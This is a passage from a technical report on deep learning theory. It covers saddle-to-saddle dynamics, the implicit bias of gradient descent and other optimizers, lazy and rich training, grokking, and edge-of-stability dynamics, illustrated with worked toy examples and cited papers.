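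Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. A unit with zero weights stays at zero if those weights make its output zero. Each of these conditions defines an invariant manifold, a set of weight settings that gradient flow can't leave, and on it the network acts like a narrower one. Some paths on these manifolds lead from one saddle to another with one more effective unit.

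A real run never starts exactly on such a manifold, and these results don't show that it will stay close to one. To address that question, Zhang and colleagues had to analyse how small weights grow, and they found two mechanisms.

In linear networks, the weights of all units grow fastest along the strongest component of the data. Suppose this component has strength s₁ and the weights start at size ε. By the time the weights along it reach order one, those along a component of strength s₂ are only about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). All the units therefore line up, and the weights are close to rank one.

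Some networks, including linear self-attention (a simplified form of attention), have units that depend on the square of their weights. In these networks, each weight near zero grows roughly like dv/dt = v², so a small difference between two weights becomes a large one. If two weights start at 0.01 and 0.008, the second is only 0.038 when the first reaches 1.

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Adding units made little difference in linear networks but shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention, because random starting weights are closer together in size when there are more units. Giving all components of the data equal strength removed every plateau except the first in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention.

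They also started linear networks with large weights of low rank, far from any saddle but close to an invariant manifold. The loss dropped immediately and then went through plateaus. A run can therefore visit saddles without starting near one.

The theory also predicts exceptions. A tanh network with small weights develops rank-one weights, like a linear network, but rank-one weights do not form an invariant manifold for tanh units, and the later stages need not follow the pattern. Large random weights are far from every such manifold and generally produce no stages. A linear network with a single output needs only one unit, so it adds no others after the first escape.

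### What is proved for deeper networks

The results about embedded saddles and invariant manifolds hold for deep networks, but Zhang and colleagues' analysis of growth covers only two layers. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025), theorists have established the whole sequence of saddles only for certain linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks with specific training data. For deeper nonlinear networks, most proofs cover training only up to the first escape from a saddle.

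ReLU networks are harder to analyze at the origin, because the loss isn't differentiable there and so has no Hessian. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) used the fact that doubling all the weights of a network with L layers multiplies its output by 2^L to treat the size of the weights separately from their direction. While the weights are tiny, their direction settles into one where steepest descent points straight away from the origin. Their size then grows rapidly.

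Bantzis and colleagues proved that in the fastest of these directions, the deeper layers are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the second singular value is smaller than the first by a factor of about ℓ^(1/4). This bound is weak at realistic depths, since the factor for layer 16 is only 2, up to a constant. Early layers can have higher rank, as in the paper's example of a first layer with rank two. The proof doesn't rule out that a run settles into a slower direction. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that after the first escape, each new saddle raises the bottleneck rank, which is the smallest number of dimensions that a network's function can pass through between input and output.

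Kumar and Haupt have a partial result for later saddles where some hidden units of a ReLU-like network have zero incoming and outgoing weights. A training run that comes close enough to such a saddle stays near it for a long time, while the small weights remain small and settle into a direction, much as they did near the origin. In their experiments the run then moved to another saddle of the same kind, but they couldn't prove this. They used the idea to develop Neuron Pursuit, a training method that starts with one neuron per layer and alternates between training the network and adding neurons with carefully chosen weights.

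For smooth activations, Rawal and DeWeese calculated how long the first escape takes. Only the layers with small starting weights matter for how the time depends on ε, the size of those weights:

| Number of layers with small weights | Escape time grows like |
|---|---|
| 1 | no dependence on ε |
| 2 | log(1/ε) |
| 3 | 1/ε |
| 4 | 1/ε² |

The rows for two and three layers match the escape times of the two-weight and three-weight networks. The total number of layers changes only the constant factor. The escape time is also inversely proportional to the correlation between the inputs and the target. The theory doesn't apply if that correlation is zero, as it is for the target x² when the inputs are symmetric around zero.

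Rawal and DeWeese found that a target made of several nonlinear features doesn't always produce several escapes. If the network has a single output, all the features begin to grow together, in proportions that the data determine. A plateau followed by a drop in the loss is therefore not enough evidence that the network has learned exactly one feature.

### Learning mechanics

Some of the researchers behind these results see them as the start of a general science. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a position paper by Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin, Arthur Jacot and eleven others, calls this science learning mechanics. Learning mechanics should predict overall quantities such as the loss, rather than individual weights, precisely enough for experiments to refute it.

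Deep linear networks are one of the paper's main examples. Like the hydrogen atom in physics, they are simple enough to solve and show what to look for elsewhere. The paper also points to simplifications in very wide networks, regularities such as the smooth fall in loss as models grow, and similar behaviour across different architectures. It argues that neural networks are unusually well suited to such a science because researchers know the exact equations of training and can record every weight. But it acknowledges that the solvable nonlinear models each cover only part of the problem and that no unified framework has emerged.

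*Quick Paper Review*, a critical response posted online, accepts that there will be some theory of this kind but doubts that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer argues that the field has so far mostly explained facts already known from experiments. Its main practical success is a set of rules for adjusting step sizes and starting weights as a model grows, but one can also find such rules by trial and error or with toy models. Engineers who train large language models told the reviewer that the academic theory hadn't helped them. The reviewer also objects that learning mechanics isn't meant to identify which algorithms a particular network has learned, so it couldn't be used to audit one.

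The position paper addresses some of these objections. It argues that the field is young and small, and that a theory can be useful for parts of a language model's behaviour without explaining all of it. It cites evidence that fine-tuning a language model changes its weights so little that a solvable linear approximation nearly holds. This connects the theory to large models, but only for a short final phase of training. The saddle-to-saddle results are further from large models, since the proofs need very small starting weights and mostly cover only two-layer networks or the first escape from a saddle.

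One commenter on the review concluded instead, from the gap between theory and language models, that what is missing is a theory of data. The position paper treats theories of data and of training as complementary, and the linear case supports this. The equation du/dt = 2u(s − u) comes from the training process, but the values of s, which determine what the network learns first, come from the data. Nobody has a comparable list of values for natural text, and the position paper notes that no one has yet found a simple description of real data.

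## Which zero-loss solution gradient descent selects

Suppose a linear model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on a single example with inputs 1 and 2 and a target of 2. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 has zero loss. Gradient descent from zero ends at (0.4, 0.8), because the gradient is always a multiple of the input (1, 2), so the weights stay on the line through zero in that direction. Of all the zero-loss solutions, this one has the smallest sum of squared weights.

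Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied linear models in which each weight is a difference of squares, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². The model can still compute exactly the same functions. If every u and v starts at α, both w's start at zero as before. Under gradient flow, each u then grows by the same factor by which its v shrinks, so uᵢvᵢ stays at α². For the single example this gives

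w₁ = 2α² sinh(s),  w₂ = 2α² sinh(2s)

where s rises from zero until w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. The function sinh(s) is close to s when s is small and grows exponentially when s is large. With a large α, s stays small and w₂ ends at about twice w₁. With a small α, s has to become large, and w₂ leaves w₁ far behind.

| Model and start | End (w₁, w₂) | Output for the new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weights, from zero | (0.40, 0.80) | 0.40 |
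| Squares, α = 1 | (0.39, 0.80) | 0.39 |
| Squares, α = 0.1 | (0.10, 0.95) | 0.10 |
| Squares, α = 0.01 | (0.01, 0.995) | 0.01 |

As α goes to zero, the end point approaches (0, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. Woodworth and colleagues proved that for any number of weights and examples, if gradient flow reaches zero loss, it selects the solution that minimizes an explicit function of the w's. As α grows, this function changes gradually from the sum of absolute values to the sum of squares.

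The last three rows of the table share one landscape, so a list of its zero-loss solutions can't explain the different end points. In his lecture slides *Opening the black box*, the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora argues more generally that the value of the loss captures training only imperfectly, because a small change to the training method can lead along a different trajectory to a different solution. He also makes the stronger claim that properties of the trajectory determine generalization. This would be false if nearly all the zero-loss solutions of a real network predicted about equally well.

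In the linear model, if only r of d inputs affect the target, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values needs a number of examples roughly proportional to r log d to generalize well, while the one with the smallest sum of squares needs a number proportional to d. Small starting weights therefore help when few inputs matter, but they slow training because it starts close to the saddle at zero.

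In the plain linear model, gradient flow goes to the zero-loss weights nearest its starting point. In the model with squares and α = 0.1, it ends at (0.10, 0.95), although the nearest zero-loss weights give (0.03, 0.99). A hidden penalty on the size of the weights doesn't explain the choice in general either. If D-th powers replace the squares, with D at least 3, gradient flow from tiny weights still approaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, whereas penalising the squared weights would minimise a different measure that depends on D.

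### Losses without a minimum

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss or its extension to several classes, the cross-entropy loss. With labels of +1 and −1, the margin m of an example is its label times the network's output, which is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which approaches zero as m grows but never reaches it.

If some weight vector w* classifies every example correctly, a linear classifier's loss has no stationary point. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof. Whatever the current weights are, moving them in the direction of w* increases every margin and so lowers the loss, which means the gradient can't be zero. During training, the weights grow forever instead of converging to a stationary point that could be analyzed.

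The predicted class depends only on the direction of the weights, and Soudry and colleagues proved that this direction does converge. Its limit is the maximum-margin direction, the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a fixed length. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient, because the pull of each example shrinks like e^(−m). In the end only these hardest examples affect the direction.

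A case with two examples can be solved exactly for the simpler loss e^(−m). The inputs are (1, 1) and (4, 0), both labelled +1. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 1), because the first example is the harder one. Gradient flow from zero starts along (5, 1), about 34 degrees away, because the easier example initially contributes more to the gradient.

| Time | Loss | Angle from the maximum-margin direction |
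|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 20° |
| 100 | 0.0049 | 6.9° |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 3.7° |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000005 | 2.6° |

The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the angle falls only in proportion to 1/log t. A classifier can therefore keep improving long after its training loss starts to look negligible.

Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between passes 50 and 4,000 through the data, the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Under the theory, both can happen because growing weights make the network more confident in its remaining mistakes, even if there are fewer of them. Most of the improvement came by pass 400, when the training error was 0.07% and the held-out error was 9.1%.

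For linear classifiers, this result connects the training path to generalization. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that standard bounds guarantee good predictions when the margin is large. The limiting direction doesn't depend on the starting weights, or on the step size if it is small enough. Minimizing the loss plus a penalty on the squared weights gives the same direction as the penalty shrinks to zero. So studying the minima of these slightly altered landscapes would have identified the direction without following any training path.

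*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee et al., 2018) proved that gradient descent still finds the maximum-margin direction for many losses that fall faster than any power of the margin, but not for losses with heavier tails. The paper also showed that, for the exponential loss, enlarging the steps as the gradient shrinks makes the margin converge much faster. The error after t steps is then proportional to log(t)/√t instead of 1/log t.

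*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the theory to deep nonlinear networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c, as in ReLU networks without biases. To compare networks with weights of different sizes, Lyu and Li divided the smallest margin by the same power of the length of the weight vector. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of this normalized margin never decreases.

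The theorem about the final direction is weaker than the one for linear classifiers. Any direction that the weights keep returning to satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin. These conditions play the role of a zero gradient in a constrained problem, so a direction can satisfy them without having the largest possible margin, just as a stationary point of the loss need not be a minimum. Lyu and Li also constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction circles forever. For ReLU networks, their proof covers gradient flow but not steps of finite size.

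In their experiments on MNIST, the normalized margin kept growing for 10,000 passes through the data, reaching about 0.00018 with a constant step size and about 0.0012 when the step size increased as the loss fell. It also became harder to make the networks misclassify images by slightly changing the input.

### Adam and other optimizers

Adam divides each weight's recent average gradient by a measure of that gradient's recent size. In the opening example, the gradient for w₂ is always twice the gradient for w₁, and the division removes this difference. Both weights therefore take equal steps from zero and reach the solution at (0.67, 0.67), apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. Among the zero-loss solutions, this is the one whose largest weight is smallest. The optimizer alone accounts for the different solution, since the model, data and starting point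 are unchanged.

The optimizer can also affect which solution training reaches in classification. On a small dataset, Soudry and colleagues found that a classifier trained with Adam labeled every training example correctly, but after two million passes through the data its weights were still not converging to the usual maximum-margin direction. Adding momentum or using random batches did not keep gradient descent from converging to that direction.

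In 2024 Chenyang Zhang, Difan Zou and Yuan Cao proved that Adam, when it trains a linear classifier on all the data at each step, maximizes the margin measured relative to the largest absolute weight rather than the weights' length. Their proof omits the small constant that Adam adds to the denominator of its update. With the constant included, Adam's steps become nearly proportional to the averaged gradient once the gradients are small enough, and the solution it selects can change again.

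Batch size can also affect which solution Adam selects. Baek, Song and Yun showed in 2025 that Adam can converge to the ordinary maximum-margin direction on certain datasets if it processes one example at a time. In the same year, Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis analysed Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. They found that, for linear classifiers with several classes, Muon maximizes a margin measured against the largest singular value of the weight matrix.

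These proofs are for linear classifiers. In 2025, Vasudeva and colleagues studied a two-layer ReLU network on artificial data for which the best boundary between the classes is curved. Gradient descent tended to learn a nearly straight boundary, while Adam tended to learn a curved one that gave better predictions. Adam isn't better in general, because gradient descent's tendency to learn straight boundaries would be an advantage if the best boundary were straight.

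### Low rank and the limits of norms

All the rules so far pick the solution that minimizes some norm, or measure of size. Researchers hoped the same would be true of deep linear networks. They usually test this on matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix's missing entries. In the matrix completion experiment described earlier, small starting weights led to low rank. Gunasekar and colleagues observed this preference in 2017 and conjectured that gradient descent minimizes the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values.

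*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. With many known entries, the networks found solutions close to the smallest nuclear norm. With few, they found solutions with a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, a continuous version of rank that gives little weight to small singular values. This effect was stronger in networks with three or four layers of weights than in those with two, and the deeper networks also filled in the missing entries more accurately.

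The growth equation that explains why linear networks learn one component at a time also explains the effect of depth, because extra layers make large singular values grow even faster relative to small ones. Arora and colleagues also proved that when the measurement matrices commute, gradient flow from tiny weights does minimize the nuclear norm at every depth. The earlier theoretical support for the conjecture came from this case, but the matrices generally don't commute when each measurement is a single matrix entry.

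Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, then found an example in which no norm works. The task is to complete a 2 × 2 matrix with one missing entry:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | a (missing) | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

Any value of the first diagonal entry, a, fits the data, and the common matrix norms are smallest at a = 0. Every exact solution has determinant a × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1. But if the layers start out balanced, gradient flow can't change the sign of the network's determinant. If the determinant starts positive, a × d must stay greater than the product of the off-diagonal entries, where d is the second diagonal entry. As d approaches its target of 0 and the off-diagonal entries approach 1, a must therefore grow without limit. For instance, when a = 101, d = 0.01 and the off-diagonal entries are both 1,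 the determinant is 0.01 and the loss is 0.00005.

Every norm of the matrix therefore goes to infinity as the loss goes to zero, while the matrix gets closer to a rank-one matrix. Finite zero-loss solutions exist, but this run can't reach any of them. Many common random initializations give a positive determinant with probability one half, however small the weights are.

The example is extreme because the known entry is exactly 0. If that entry is 0.01 instead, a run that starts from a positive determinant can fit the data with a finite matrix, but the unknown entry a must still reach at least 100. The run therefore does not minimize any of the usual norms. Razin and Cohen's proof that the loss reaches zero covers only two layers and a particular starting point. They relied on experiments for other cases.

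They suggested that gradient descent tends to find low-rank solutions instead. Their experiments supported this for tensor factorization, a nonlinear relative of matrix completion that uses arrays with more than two dimensions, and *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) adds a theoretical result for the same case. Ordinary networks would need their own definition of rank, and it is still a hypothesis that some such definition explains why they generalize.

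### Lazy and rich training

In the opening example, the model with squares gave nearly the same answer as the plain linear model when α was large. The reason applies to nonlinear networks too. Near its starting weights w₀, any smooth network is approximately linear in its weights:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here ∇f(w₀, x) is the gradient of the output on input x with respect to the weights. If training fits the data before the weights move far enough to change these gradients, the approximation holds throughout the run and training is lazy. In rich training, the gradients change and the network learns new features.

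The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w, x) · ∇f(w, x′)

In the two-weight network from the start of the report, K is a² + b² when both inputs are 1. K rises from 4.01 to 4.46 in the run from (2, 0.1) and from 0.41 to 2.00 in the run from (0.5, 0.4), so the first run is much closer to lazy training.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that under a standard scaling of the weights, in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, a network's neural tangent kernel doesn't depend on the random initialization and stays constant during training. With squared error, the network's outputs then follow a linear differential equation, so each component of the error shrinks exponentially, fastest for those with the largest kernel eigenvalues. If all the eigenvalues are positive, training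 reaches zero loss, and the kernel also determines the predictions on new inputs. For a kind of network that can't learn features, this answers two of the three questions about learning: why training reaches low loss and which solution it reaches.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that lazy training does not require a wide network. If the output of any smooth model starts at zero and is multiplied by a large factor, the weights need to move only a tiny distance to fit the targets, too little to change the gradients much. Larger starting weights have the same effect in homogeneous networks if the initial output stays moderate. Scaling the output down makes the weights move further. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes how scaling down the last layer more strongly as the network widens allows even infinitely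 wide networks to learn features.

Chizat and colleagues compared the regimes by training a two-layer ReLU network to match the outputs of a teacher network with three hidden neurons. When the starting weights were small, the trained network's neurons moved to align with the teacher's. With large starting weights, they hardly moved, and the test loss was higher. In a two-dimensional version, both kinds of run reached nearly zero training loss, so they differed in which solution they reached.

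They then multiplied the output of the image classifier VGG-11 by factors of up to 10 million. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped and levelled off as training became lazy. Widening the networks didn't help much:

| Network | Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11 | Standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11 | Lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet | Standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
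| Wide ResNet | Lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

This is good evidence that these classifiers don't normally train lazily, but weaker evidence about which zero-loss solution is best, because the lazy networks never came close to fitting the training images. Chizat and colleagues attribute the poor fit to very unequal eigenvalues, which make some parts of the error shrink extremely slowly.

Solving the kernel equations directly avoids that problem and leaves a much smaller gap. Arora reports 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an infinitely wide convolutional network in the lazy regime and 83% for the corresponding finite network. A modified kernel reached 89%. On 90 small datasets, the kernel method did slightly better than ordinary networks, averaging 82% accuracy against 81%. A fixed set of features can evidently be good enough, particularly when there is little data to learn better ones from.

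### Grokking

In 2022 Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on arithmetic tasks, such as modular addition, could fit all their training examples while doing badly on new ones, then suddenly generalize after much more training. They called this grokking. Because the training loss is close to zero both before and after the change, researchers can compare two solutions from the same run.

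Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that the network first fits the data using its initial features and only later learns features that generalize. They expect a delay when three conditions hold:

- The initial kernel suits the task badly.
- The dataset is large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fall together.
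- Training starts in the lazy regime.

The third condition is easy to manipulate. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) describes several ways to leave the lazy regime, including smaller starting weights, a smaller output and larger targets. It reports that Kumar and colleagues used such methods to eliminate the delay in various settings. Their evidence covers handwritten digits, one-layer transformers and teacher-student networks. It is stronger than a correlation because they changed the supposed cause and the delay changed with it.

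Lazy training alone doesn't explain why a network would keep changing after it fits the data. In many experiments, weight decay causes this by shrinking all the weights a little at every step. The model with squares shows how this can happen. Weight decay of strength λ makes the products uᵢvᵢ shrink like e^(−2λt). Once the model fits its example, its solution at time t is nearly the same as the one it would have reached from the smaller start αe^(−λt).

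With α = 1 and λ = 0.001, the model fits the example within 0.2 units of time, with weights (0.39, 0.80). The weights reach (0.10, 0.95) only after about 2,300 units, and (0.01, 0.995) after about 4,600. If the correct weights are (0, 1), the model takes thousands of times longer to generalize than to fit the data. Without weight decay, the weights would stay at (0.39, 0.80). The change is gradual, so this toy model accounts for the delay in generalization but not for its suddenness.

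*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formally analyses the same two phases, in which training quickly approaches the lazy solution and then drifts slowly along the set of zero-loss solutions towards the rich one. It also notes that without weight decay the transition tends to be much later and less sharp.

Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that weight decay favours the more efficient of two solutions, memorizing the examples or learning a general rule. The more efficient solution is the one that produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Memorizing requires larger weights as the number of examples grows, but a general rule does not, so the rule is more efficient above some critical dataset size. The network comes to rely on the rule late in training because it learns the rule more slowly than it memorizes.

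Varma and colleagues confirmed two new predictions of this account on modular addition. A network that had already generalized returned to poor test accuracy when they continued training it on a dataset well below the critical size. Near the critical size, some networks improved late but only to partial accuracy. An explanation based only on a one-way move from lazy to rich training would not predict the first result.

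The two explanations are compatible and describe the same drift in the model with squares, where moving from the lazy to the rich solution also reduces the sum of the squared u's and v's from about 4.2 to 1. The role of weight size is less certain in real networks. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), many experiments have found a correlation between weight size and grokking, but it remains unclear whether one causes the other.

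In 2025, Xiaotian Zhang and colleagues challenged the focus on weight size by comparing grokking to the relaxation of glass. A liquid that cools too fast gets stuck in a disordered state, then slowly settles into a more stable one. In this analogy, training loss corresponds to energy, memorization to the fast cooling, and generalization to the slow settling. They sampled the weights of small transformers on arithmetic tasks to estimate how many weight settings produce each combination of training loss and test accuracy. Among settings with low training loss, those that generalize took up more of the weight space, and the researchers found no rare intermediate state that a network would have to pass through by luck.

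They also built an optimizer from a sampling method used in physics. It did not limit the size of the weights, and it found solutions with large weights that generalized without the delay. Generalization on these tasks therefore does not require small weights. Small weights may still explain why ordinary training with weight decay eventually generalizes, since the new optimizer takes a different path.

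## Recordings of real training runs

The exact solutions and convergence proofs cover simplified networks, very small steps or special starting points. In other cases, researchers can train the network and log the gradient, curvature and weights. These logs contain regular patterns that gradient flow doesn't predict, because many of them depend on the step size.

### The edge of stability

The step size limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle in. Take a one-dimensional bowl with curvature s, so that L = sx²/2. The slope is sx, and one step changes x to

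x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x

The distance from the minimum shrinks only if 1 − ηs lies between −1 and 1, so s must be below 2/η. Above this limit, each step lands on the other side of the bowl, farther from the minimum than before. In a bowl with many dimensions, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the sharpness determines whether gradient descent converges.

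In the two-weight network, a step size of 0.5 gives a sharpness limit of 4. Gradient flow from (2, 0.1) ended at a minimum with sharpness 4.46. Gradient descent with this step size can't settle there, because each step multiplies a small displacement across the valley by 1 − 0.5 × 4.46 = −1.23. When gradient descent starts from the same point, the product ab jumps from 0.2 to 1.84, then to 0.08 and 1.37. The run ends at (1.57, 0.64), where the sharpness is 2.88.

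Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, recorded the sharpness of networks trained with the gradient over all the examples. One network, with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units, learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. Its sharpness rose, a pattern they call progressive sharpening, until it reached 200, the limit for the step size of 0.01. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little farther each time, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked.

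On a quadratic loss, the swings would have kept growing, but here the loss soon began to fall again, unevenly, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability and found it across a range of architectures, tasks and step sizes.

Very small steps avoid the edge but make training slow. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps with a step size small enough to stay below the limit, and 1,000 with a larger one. The slowdown is much greater for standard networks on CIFAR-10. Under gradient flow, the sharpness of a VGG image classifier rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6, so ordinary gradient descent could follow that path only with a step size below 0.0009.

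The limit depends on the optimizer. With standard momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, the sharpness rises to a limit of (2 + 2β)/η instead. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, 2022) reports a limit of 38/η for Adam at its usual momentum setting, with curvature measured after rescaling each weight as Adam does.

### Recordings and causes

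*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* counts the edge of stability among the field's simple empirical laws and compares such laws to Kepler's. Kepler described the orbits of the planets accurately, but their cause was unknown until Newton explained it. Similarly, a log of a training run records which quantities changed together and in what order, but not what caused the changes.

A recording of a single run can still refute a theory. Many convergence proofs assume that the sharpness stays below 2/η and the loss falls at every step, but one successful run at the edge of stability shows that training can succeed without either condition.

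To test whether the step size limits the sharpness, Cohen and colleagues trained a network with a step size of 2/200 until the sharpness reached its limit of 200, then reduced the step size to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness started rising immediately and stopped at the new limit of 300. Since they changed nothing else, the larger step size must have been holding it down. They did not test whether lower sharpness leads to better predictions, and they don't claim that it does.

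### Self-stabilization

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why the swings don't grow until training breaks down. They added the cubic term to a quadratic approximation of the loss to describe how the curvature changes from place to place. A quadratic approximation alone can't explain why the swings stay limited, because its curvature is the same everywhere.

A loss with two weights is enough to see how this works. It simplifies an example from Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*:

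L = yx²/2 − εy

Here x is the position across a valley, y is the position along it and ε is a small number. On the valley floor, where x = 0, the curvature across the valley is y. The loss falls slowly as y grows, so training moves towards sharper parts of the valley. Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηy and adds η(ε − x²/2) to y. With η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, the limit on the sharpness is 6.67, and a run goes through a cycle:

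1. While y is below 6.67, x shrinks towards zero and y grows by about 0.003 per step.
2. When y passes 6.67, x starts to change sign at every step, and its size grows.
3. Once x² is greater than 0.02, y falls, because the slope of the valley walls along y outweighs that of the floor.
4. When y drops below 6.67, x shrinks again, and after a while y resumes its growth.

The cycle turns around a balance point where y stays at 6.67 and x alternates between 0.14 and −0.14. Berthier's full example also has an x³ term, which makes the fluctuations of y shrink over time.

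For a general loss, let w̄ be the midpoint of the swings, u their direction and x their size. The average gradient at the two ends, w̄ + xu and w̄ − xu, is

∇L(w̄) + (x²/2) ∇(curvature along u) + smaller terms

The contributions of the curvature have opposite signs at the two ends of each swing and cancel. This leaves the ordinary gradient plus a term that moves the midpoint towards lower curvature and grows with the square of the swings' size. Damian and colleagues concluded that gradient descent at the edge of stability behaves as if it were minimizing the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η.

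The two-weight network reproduces the half of this cycle that lowers the sharpness. Steps of finite size shrink a² − b² whenever ab is not 1, so oscillations in ab move the run towards flatter minima. In a run with η = 0.5 that starts at ab = 1.01, next to the minimum with sharpness 4.46, the error in ab grows from 0.01 to 0.40 in 21 steps. The error then shrinks, and the run settles at a minimum with sharpness 3.53, about as far below the limit of 4 as it started above it. The sharpness does not rise again because the loss is zero all along this valley.

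Arora, Li and Panigrahi (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability in Deep Learning*, analysed movement along such valleys more generally. They showed that gradient descent at the edge of stability can follow a definite path along the set of minima, even without random noise. The step size can therefore affect which zero-loss solution it reaches, as in the two-weight network.

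### Central flow

Gradient flow stops being a good model at the edge, because a smooth curve can't jump from side to side. In 2025 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proposed a smooth curve for the midpoint of the swings, which they called the central flow. When there is only one direction at the limit, its equation is

dw̄/dt = −η [∇L(w̄) + (σ²/2) ∇S(w̄)]

where S is the sharpness, σ² is the average squared size of the swings and t counts steps. In words, the midpoint moves down the slope of the loss and, in proportion to σ², down the slope of the sharpness.

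The model doesn't follow the swings to find σ². While S is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the equation is ordinary gradient flow. At the limit, σ² takes whatever value stops the sharpness from rising. Setting the rate of change of S to zero gives

σ² = −2 (∇S · ∇L) / |∇S|²

In the valley example, the formula gives 2ε = 0.02, which matches swings of 0.14 on either side. If the gradient of the loss already leads to lower sharpness, the formula gives a negative number, so σ² is zero and the run leaves the edge.

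Large networks often have several eigenvalues at the limit at once. In that case, a matrix Σ replaces σ² and records the size and direction of all the swings. In the model, swings occur only in directions whose curvature equals 2/η, and Σ takes a value that keeps any of these curvatures from rising further.

According to Berthier, Cohen and colleagues found that the central flow approximates the averaged path very well across many datasets and architectures. This is stronger evidence than the plateau in the sharpness alone, because the central flow predicts where the weights go. But the central flow was built around the observation that the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, so it can't explain why the sharpness stops there.

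### The models of 2026

In 2026 several researchers tried to derive the behaviour at the edge from gradient descent itself. *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) treats two consecutive weight settings as the ends of a rod and gives equations for its midpoint and extent. On a quadratic loss, the equations yield the sharpness limit of 2/η, below which the rod shrinks and above which it grows. The paper also analyses the loss Sw²/2 − Qw⁴/4, whose curvature decreases away from the centre. When S is above 2/η, the squared half-length of the rod settles at (S − 2/η)/Q. The swings stay finite because their ends reach places with lower curvature.

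Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, uses separate equations for the midpoint, the direction of the swings and their size x. The last of these is

dx/dt = (S − 2/η) x

Here t is the number of steps times η. The equation accounts for the delay before the loss spikes. When the sharpness first crosses the limit, x is tiny and takes many steps to grow, so the sharpness overshoots in the meantime. Marion's simulations reproduce this overshoot and the spikes in the loss, which central flow averages out. They take about three times as much computation as gradient descent at the coarsest setting, and they don't require solving a constrained problem at every step, as central flow does. Marion also found that the original Rod Flow equations do not capture the start of self-stabilization.

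Berthier derived central flow as the exact limit of gradient descent on a loss g + εh as ε shrinks, where g forms a steep valley and εh is a gentle slope along it. In this limit, the motion separates into three speeds. The swings across the valley change at every step, the self-stabilization cycle takes a number of steps proportional to 1/√ε, and movement along the valley takes a number proportional to 1/ε. Central flow describes only the movement along the valley. The derivation matches terms of equal size and is not a rigorous proof. It also assumes that the path stays where the sharpness is at most 2/η, and Berthier mentions artificial examples in which this assumption fails and central flow gives the wrong prediction.

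Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derived both flows from a function that Litman had introduced earlier in the year:

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − |w − w′|² / 2η

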